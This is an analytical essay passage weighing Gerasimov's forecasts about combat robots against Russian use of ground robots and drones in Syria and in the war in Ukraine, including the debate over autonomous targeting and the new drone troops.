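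The ground robot with the best record in Syria was the Uran-6, a tracked mine-clearer. Its operator can stay up to a kilometre away and watch through four cameras while it moves at up to five kilometres an hour. Lieutenant General Yuri Stavitsky, head of the engineer troops, told the newspaper *Izvestia* in January 2018 that it had proved highly effective there. He also praised the Skarabei, a nearly silent vehicle 15 centimetres high that searches tunnels, and the Sfera, a ball with cameras that survives a five-metre drop. Stavitsky was praising his own service's equipment, but his claims are easy to believe because mines do not move and an engineer can stop a robot, retrieve it and try again.

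The Uran-9 had a much harder job. It is a small uncrewed tank with a 30-millimetre cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and flamethrower rockets, and its published range is five kilometres by day and three at night. In June 2018, according to press reports, Andrei Anisimov of the defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute told a conference in St Petersburg how it had performed in Syria. Operators had repeatedly lost control of it, and among buildings they could steer it from no more than a few hundred metres away. There had also been problems with the gun, sights and running gear. Anisimov reportedly concluded that such robots would be unfit for ordinary combat for another ten to fifteen years.

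Other Russian specialists described the same weaknesses. In 2015 Dul'nev and two co-authors wrote that remote control of ground robots worked only within line of sight. A cannon with a range of five kilometres is much less useful when its operator has to follow a few hundred metres behind. In 2019 officers were still trying to eliminate delays in firing and work out how to repair robots in the field.

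The least reliable story from Syria describes a "high-technology" assault in which Russian robots attacked together with Syrian infantry and Russian artillery, while a drone watched and an Andromeda-D command system directed everyone. The Russian news site *Vzglyad* carried it in February 2017, and Thomas labels it a "blogosphere report". The results of the Uran-9 trials and the number of his assault robots that Dul'nev still wanted developed give good reason to doubt that robots led the attack. Even if the story is accurate, the robots fought alongside soldiers and not as an independent unit.

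### Who decides to fire

In the translated passages from 2013 to 2019, Gerasimov never says whether a human must decide when a robot fires or whether a machine may. He comes closest in 2018, when he mentions "remotely-controlled" strike systems, but he was describing the robots of that time and set no rule for later ones.

The Russian officers Dul'nev and V. V. Korablin wrote in the Academy's journal in 2019 that deciding when to open fire was a difficult problem, and that for now the army trusted the decision only to a human working by remote control. Several systems worked this way. Unikum could find a target, but an operator was responsible for the attack. Khishchnik, a spider-like robot, could look for targets on its own but engaged them only on command. The two officers were describing the army's practice at the time and did not rule out a change.

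N. A. Rudianov and V. S. Khrushchev listed the advantages of autonomous ground robots in *Military Thought* the same year. Such robots would be harder to jam, need fewer operators, travel further and avoid the delays of "man-machine dialogue". Much the same problems had crippled the Uran-9 in Syria, which gave engineers a practical reason to remove the operator. In February 2019 experts at the 3rd Central Research Institute suggested giving robots "intellectual systems" that could make decisions about movement and about the use of equipment, including weapons. Thomas infers that the ministry appeared to support robots that use weapons independently. That goes a little far, since the suggestion came from researchers at one of the ministry's institutes and the ministry had not announced a policy.

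In August 2018 the *Moscow Times*, citing the business daily *Kommersant*, reported that the Russian government opposed an international ban on "killer robots". Depending on its terms, a ban could have outlawed the kind of machine that the institute's experts proposed six months later.

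## The forecasts compared with the war in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 with a plan for a short war. Gerasimov, as Chief of the General Staff, headed the body that planned the invasion. On 11 January 2023 the Defence Ministry also gave him overall command of the forces there, in place of General Sergei Surovikin. His forecasts can therefore be checked against a war he has commanded for nearly four years.

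### Robots on the battlefield

In the air, robots have filled the battlefield much as Gerasimov said they would. Baluyevsky and Pukhov (2026), in *The Digital War Is the New Reality*, cite Russian statistics from the beginning of 2025 in which drones accounted for more than 70 percent of military casualties. Yuri Baluyevsky was Chief of the General Staff from 2004 to 2008, and Ruslan Pukhov directs a defence think tank in Moscow. They write that every month each side buys hundreds of thousands of FPV drones, small craft that a pilot steers through a live camera view. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* cites General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, who attributes up to 70 percent of lost weapons and vehicles, rather than casualties, to drones.

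Ukrainian drones struck 77,000 Russian targets in October 2025, according to *77,000 Targets Struck and 300,000 kg of Cargo on the Ground* (2025) from ArmyInform, the Ukrainian defence ministry's news agency. In December, drone units flew about 339,000 missions while ground robots carried out nearly 2,100, or about 160 flights for every ground mission, according to ArmyInform's *December became the first Month in which USF Units eliminated as many occupiers...* (2026). An army praising its own drone crews may well exaggerate, but hardly by enough to account for a gap that wide.

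Russia's output is also large, though the figures come from Ukraine. Syrskyi puts it at more than 400 long-range drones a day in Ukrinform's *Syrskyi: Russia produces over 400 long-range drones daily*. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* reports that by autumn 2026 Russia was building 2,000 jet-powered Geran attack drones a month and had about 10,000 of the older propeller-driven kind in storage.

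In 2013 Gerasimov listed flying robots last, after those that walk, crawl and jump. In the war, ground robots have come later than flying ones and in far smaller numbers, and they are mostly used for transport. Ukraine's ground robots moved 300,000 kilograms of supplies in October 2025. In Ukrinform's *AFU scales up use of drones and ground robots*, a Ukrainian officer recalls two soldiers who went to a position for two months but stayed for five or six, until a robot brought them out. The number of ground robots may soon grow quickly. According to Ukrinform's *Syrskyi holds meeting with commanders of unmanned systems units*, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to contract 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, though contracts don't guarantee delivery.

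Russia's ground robots seem to be at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the head of the Ground Forces, Colonel General Andrei Mordvichev, told Putin that the army had worked out tactics for them. *Путину доложили об опыте использования роботов российскими военными* (Петров, 2026) reports that paratroopers had just dropped two models, both used to support assault groups, by parachute for the first time, in an exercise. A month later the chief of the radiation, chemical and biological defence troops announced that trials of robots for special tasks in the war zone were complete (*Ртищев*, RT на русском, 2026). Both are official claims, and even if true, they describe an army still introducing ground robots in the fifth year of the war.

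### Robots fighting alone

The war has produced some evidence for both readings of Gerasimov's robot unit fighting "independently". If "independently" means without soldiers alongside, Ukraine has come closest. In December 2024 its Khartiia Brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and drones and no infantry. In July 2025 its 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said that its drones and ground robots had taken a position and captured Russian soldiers with no Ukrainian infantry present. People steered the machines remotely, and each attack was a single action by a brigade made up mostly of soldiers.

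Russia may be aiming for the same thing. Baluyevsky and Pukhov cite DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, which describes efforts to spare the assault groups by using only drones for assaults and fire support. But DeepState also describes Russian infantry still advancing on foot.

If "independently" means without an operator, the evidence depends on which tasks the machine does itself. A person chooses the target for a remotely controlled drone and steers it all the way there. With automatic guidance in the last stage, a person still chooses the target, but software flies the final stretch. The machine fights without an operator only when software also chooses the target. Jamming pushes both armies towards more automation because it cuts the radio link, usually close to the target.

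*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), has the most detailed independent evidence on the Russian side. Engineers and volunteers first built the Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood drone, in garages. Its operator locks on to a target, and a small computer then keeps the drone pointed at it even if the signal drops. The computer follows contrast and movement and cannot tell a tank from a lorry. CSIS says that every mass-produced version now has this lock-on feature. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and roughly 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated attack drone that costs around ten times as much as even the best-equipped Molniya.

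With the Lancet, too, people choose the target. One operator described switching on an aid called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists doubt that the final approach was automated in one well-known attack on a fast naval drone. They told CSIS that the flight path in the video looked as if a person was steering.

The V2U is a small attack drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they examined in June and July 2025, but no modem or other radio link in those from October and November, so nobody could steer the later drones in flight. The missing radio does not prove that the software picks the target, since a drone can also fly to preset coordinates without one. But the V2U would hardly need its powerful Nvidia computer and image-recognition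 software for that. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

CSIS's most dramatic example is less convincing. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked together. The drones probably still had modems then, so an operator may have intervened. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognize each other by their wing markings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. If the account is right, the seven drones are the closest example so far of Gerasimov's robot unit in the stricter sense, but they were single-use munitions that could not hold a position or fight again.

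Other observers were more sceptical. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that the revolution had not yet reached either army, though this was before the V2Us without modems appeared. In January 2026, Baluyevsky and Pukhov still placed drones "capable of attacking autonomously" in the future, and expected AI to remain secondary to cheap components and networks for a long time.

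Russian officials have claimed less than CSIS has. In December 2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said that deliveries of drones with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation had begun that year, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). The following June he listed the uses of AI as recognizing objects, locking on to targets and navigating, according to *Белоусов заявил, что ВС РФ создают витрину данных для применения ИИ* (2026) from Звезда, the ministry's television channel. Neither statement establishes who chooses the target. In July he conceded that processing the data on board was technically difficult and that engineers were still working on it, according to Звезда's *Белоусов рассказал о внедрении ИИ в дроны на пункте управления группировки «Центр»* (2026).

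The bolder claim, of a Geran that uses AI to track and destroy targets, came from a commentator whom the state news agency Sputnik had asked to respond to Belousov (*West Lags Behind Russia's Next-Gen Model of Drone Warfare*, 2026). The commentator called the drone a breakthrough but gave no evidence of how it chose its targets.

### Large forces and non-military means

Gerasimov's forecast that head-on clashes between large formations would fade looked wrong in February 2022, when Russia sent long armoured columns towards Kyiv, but it looks much more accurate now. Baluyevsky and Pukhov write that "the time of big battalions has passed." They explain that drones can observe almost everything near the front, so neither army can gather a large force in secret. Russian infantry moves in groups of two to four, avoids firefights, and creeps past Ukrainian positions to find the drone operators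 and mortar crews behind them. Tanks are no longer the main means of breaking through.

In February 2026 Bekkhan Ozdoyev of the Russian state arms corporation Rostec told TASS that nobody could be sure a future war would be solely a drone war, and that people who thought so were generalizing from one conflict. Rostec makes armoured vehicles, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but his warning about generalizing is fair.

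Large formations have faded, as Gerasimov expected, though the armies are as big as ever and have only spread out. The contactless war he forecast has not replaced them. Both sides now strike far behind the front, but the strikes have not ended the war, and infantry still has to take the ground slowly.

The ratio of four non-military methods to one military method is harder to test because it has no unit of measurement. A trade embargo and an artillery barrage would each count as one method. There has been plenty of non-military pressure. Russia used political, economic and informational means against Ukraine for years before 2022, and Western governments answered the invasion with sanctions. But the Russian pressure did not subdue Ukraine, so Putin invaded. In Gerasimov's sequence, open force completes a success that is already nearly won, and Russia had no such success in 2022.

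The sanctions have had limits too. CSIS identified 705 components useful for AI in Russian uncrewed systems, and more than half came from companies based in the United States. Both sides now attack each other's economies with explosives. Putin ordered more strikes on Ukrainian bridges and energy facilities on the same day in October 2026 that Gerasimov accused Ukraine of mass strikes on civilian sites, according to Lenta.ru's *Герасимов заявил о пятикратном росте числа запускаемых ВСУ в сторону России дронов* (2026). This fits Gerasimov's 2018 forecast that the enemy's economy would be among the first targets, but not the idea that non-military means would outweigh military ones. His other statement from 2013, that the role of the armed forces was "only growing", has held up better than his ratio of non-military to military means.

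### Rubikon, the drone troops and Svod

The Russian army learned to use drones largely from outsiders. In 2022 the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel, a group of drone engineers who also taught operators. According to CSIS, it grew into a network with centres in about 20 cities and trained thousands of people. The regular army began to catch up under Sergei Shoigu, Belousov's predecessor. TASS's *Russia starts to leverage assault units, drone forces in military strategy shift* reports that Shoigu announced the formation of assault units and drone crews.

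In August 2024 the Defence Ministry set up the Rubikon centre, which is both an elite combat unit and a school. It took in experienced volunteer formations, and its operators travel to different parts of the front to fight and to teach. Ukrainian units noticed that Russian drones had begun to target heavy Ukrainian bomber drones, antennas, satellite terminals and the supply lines of drone crews. These accounts are stronger evidence than the ministry's praise of its own centre because they come from the units under attack.

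Belousov announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in December 2024, and its deputy commander declared it established in November 2025. Syrskyi, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, says it has 80,000 troops and that Russia plans to expand it to 165,500 in 2026 and almost 210,000 by 2030. Its current commander is Colonel General Denis Lyamin, who in mid-July 2026 was still chief of staff of the "Centre" grouping, one of Russia's regional commands in Ukraine.

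Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), drawing on the Polish reserve colonel Ireneusz Kulesza, traces the chain of command for eight of the branch's brigades. Six are attached to the groupings at the front and to the military districts or the airborne forces behind them. The other two belong to the reserve of the Supreme Commander-in-Chief, Putin. The groupings answer to Gerasimov as overall commander, so he probably controls most of these brigades in battle, though Belousov's ministry built the branch.

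These are the first large Russian formations organized around robots, but they still rely on large numbers of human operators. That is nearly the opposite of what Gerasimov forecast in 2013, a unit with robots and no soldiers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* points out that operators inside ordinary units work closely with the infantry, artillery and engineers around them, and that centralizing them in a separate branch could break those ties. It also found the existing detachments unevenly equipped and largely dependent on volunteers for training.

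Gerasimov wrote in 2013 that mobile groups already shared one picture of the battlefield. In July 2026, Russia was still testing Svod, an information system meant to give its own troops such a picture. Belousov presented Svod in December 2025. He said it would give everyone from platoon commanders upwards satellite images, maps, weather and live data on the air and ground situation, according to TASS's *Svod system data can be used to train military AIs*.

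Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin said in November 2026 that the armed forces were introducing AI systems to help with battlefield decisions and were testing some in combat. In the same interview, which Sputnik Србија's *Руска војска* (2026) summarizes, he said that Svod only shares information and that commanders alone make decisions and give orders. But the ministry stores the data, and Shcherbinin told the newspaper *Kommersant* that it could be used to train military neural networks and AI decision systems. These are official claims about a system that few outsiders have seen working.

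### What Gerasimov has said since 2022

Most of the credit for these changes goes to Belousov, an economist who became defence minister in May 2024. He announced the new branch, presented Svod, and has spoken most often about AI in drones. The commentator Igor Korotchenko, in *Drones are the backbone of modern warfare* (2025), likewise credits Belousov's patronage for Rubikon. Mordvichev reported on the ground robots. The General Staff, which by law develops the armed forces, must have helped form the new branch, but public accounts of its creation describe no particular role for Gerasimov.

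Gerasimov himself has spoken as a commander reporting results. On 18 December 2025 he told foreign military attachés that the new drone troops had become an indispensable part of Russian combat operations and were steadily improving their tactics, according to the Chinese financial news service 智通財經 (2025). In the same briefing he made claims about the front, which the Institute for the Study of War treated as exaggerated in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 19, 2025* (2025).

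In October 2026 Gerasimov gave Putin figures on Ukrainian drones. He said Russian air defences had intercepted about 120 drones and missiles a day over Russian regions in January, and more than five times as many by September. He put the September total at over 15,000 and said that air defences destroyed 98 percent of Ukrainian drones. The figures don't quite match, since five times 120 a day would make at least 18,000 in a month. If he is right about the 98 percent, some 300 still got through in September. Lenta.ru reports no outside check of these figures, and he had good reason to make his air defences look effective. Still, the remarks show how far his subject has moved since 2013, from the question of how to fight a robotized enemy to counts of actual enemy drones.

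### The shortage of drones in 2022

Gerasimov had been talking about robots for nine years when Russia invaded Ukraine, but his army did not have enough of them. CSIS describes the army as unprepared, in both equipment and personnel, for the spread of drones. Supplies were erratic, there was no organized drone training, and many commanders, whose experience came from earlier wars, were slow to adapt. Officers who saw the problem sometimes had to work against their own institution. This is a serious criticism of Gerasimov, because his duties included foresight and setting requirements for weapons.

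Gerasimov's defenders can point first to the weakness of Russian industry. Before the war, Russian drones depended on foreign parts and often broke down. The firm Kronshtadt promised swarms and AI from 2021 on, but its large Orion drone proved easy to shoot down, and by August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The Kremlin also decided how to divide money between drones, tanks and missiles. An army that expects a short war also has no reason to stockpile hundreds of thousands of small drones.

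The last point helps Gerasimov least, because his own staff planned the war, although Putin chose to start it. The point about industry is stronger, but it also reveals a gap in the forecast. In 2013 Gerasimov described how robots would move but did not discuss what they would cost. The drones that changed the war were cheap, and the first Molniyas reportedly cost about 300 dollars. *Future wars will be won not only by those...* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's forces until 2024, made much the same point about the new jet-powered Geran. He thinks it has turned an expensive Cold War missile into a cheap weapon that an army can fire in bulk. Baluyevsky and Pukhov think Russia's problem here goes beyond any general's decisions, because commercial companies in China and the United States develop most of the small drones and Russia's own market is too small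 for it to keep up.

A lack of money or factories does not explain the missing training, because teaching officers what drones do to a battlefield takes few drones and no new industry. The insurgents' attacks on Khmeimim had already given the General Staff a reason to start, but volunteers set up the first schools. The ministry opened Rubikon only in August 2024, nineteen months after Gerasimov took command in Ukraine and three months after Belousov became minister.
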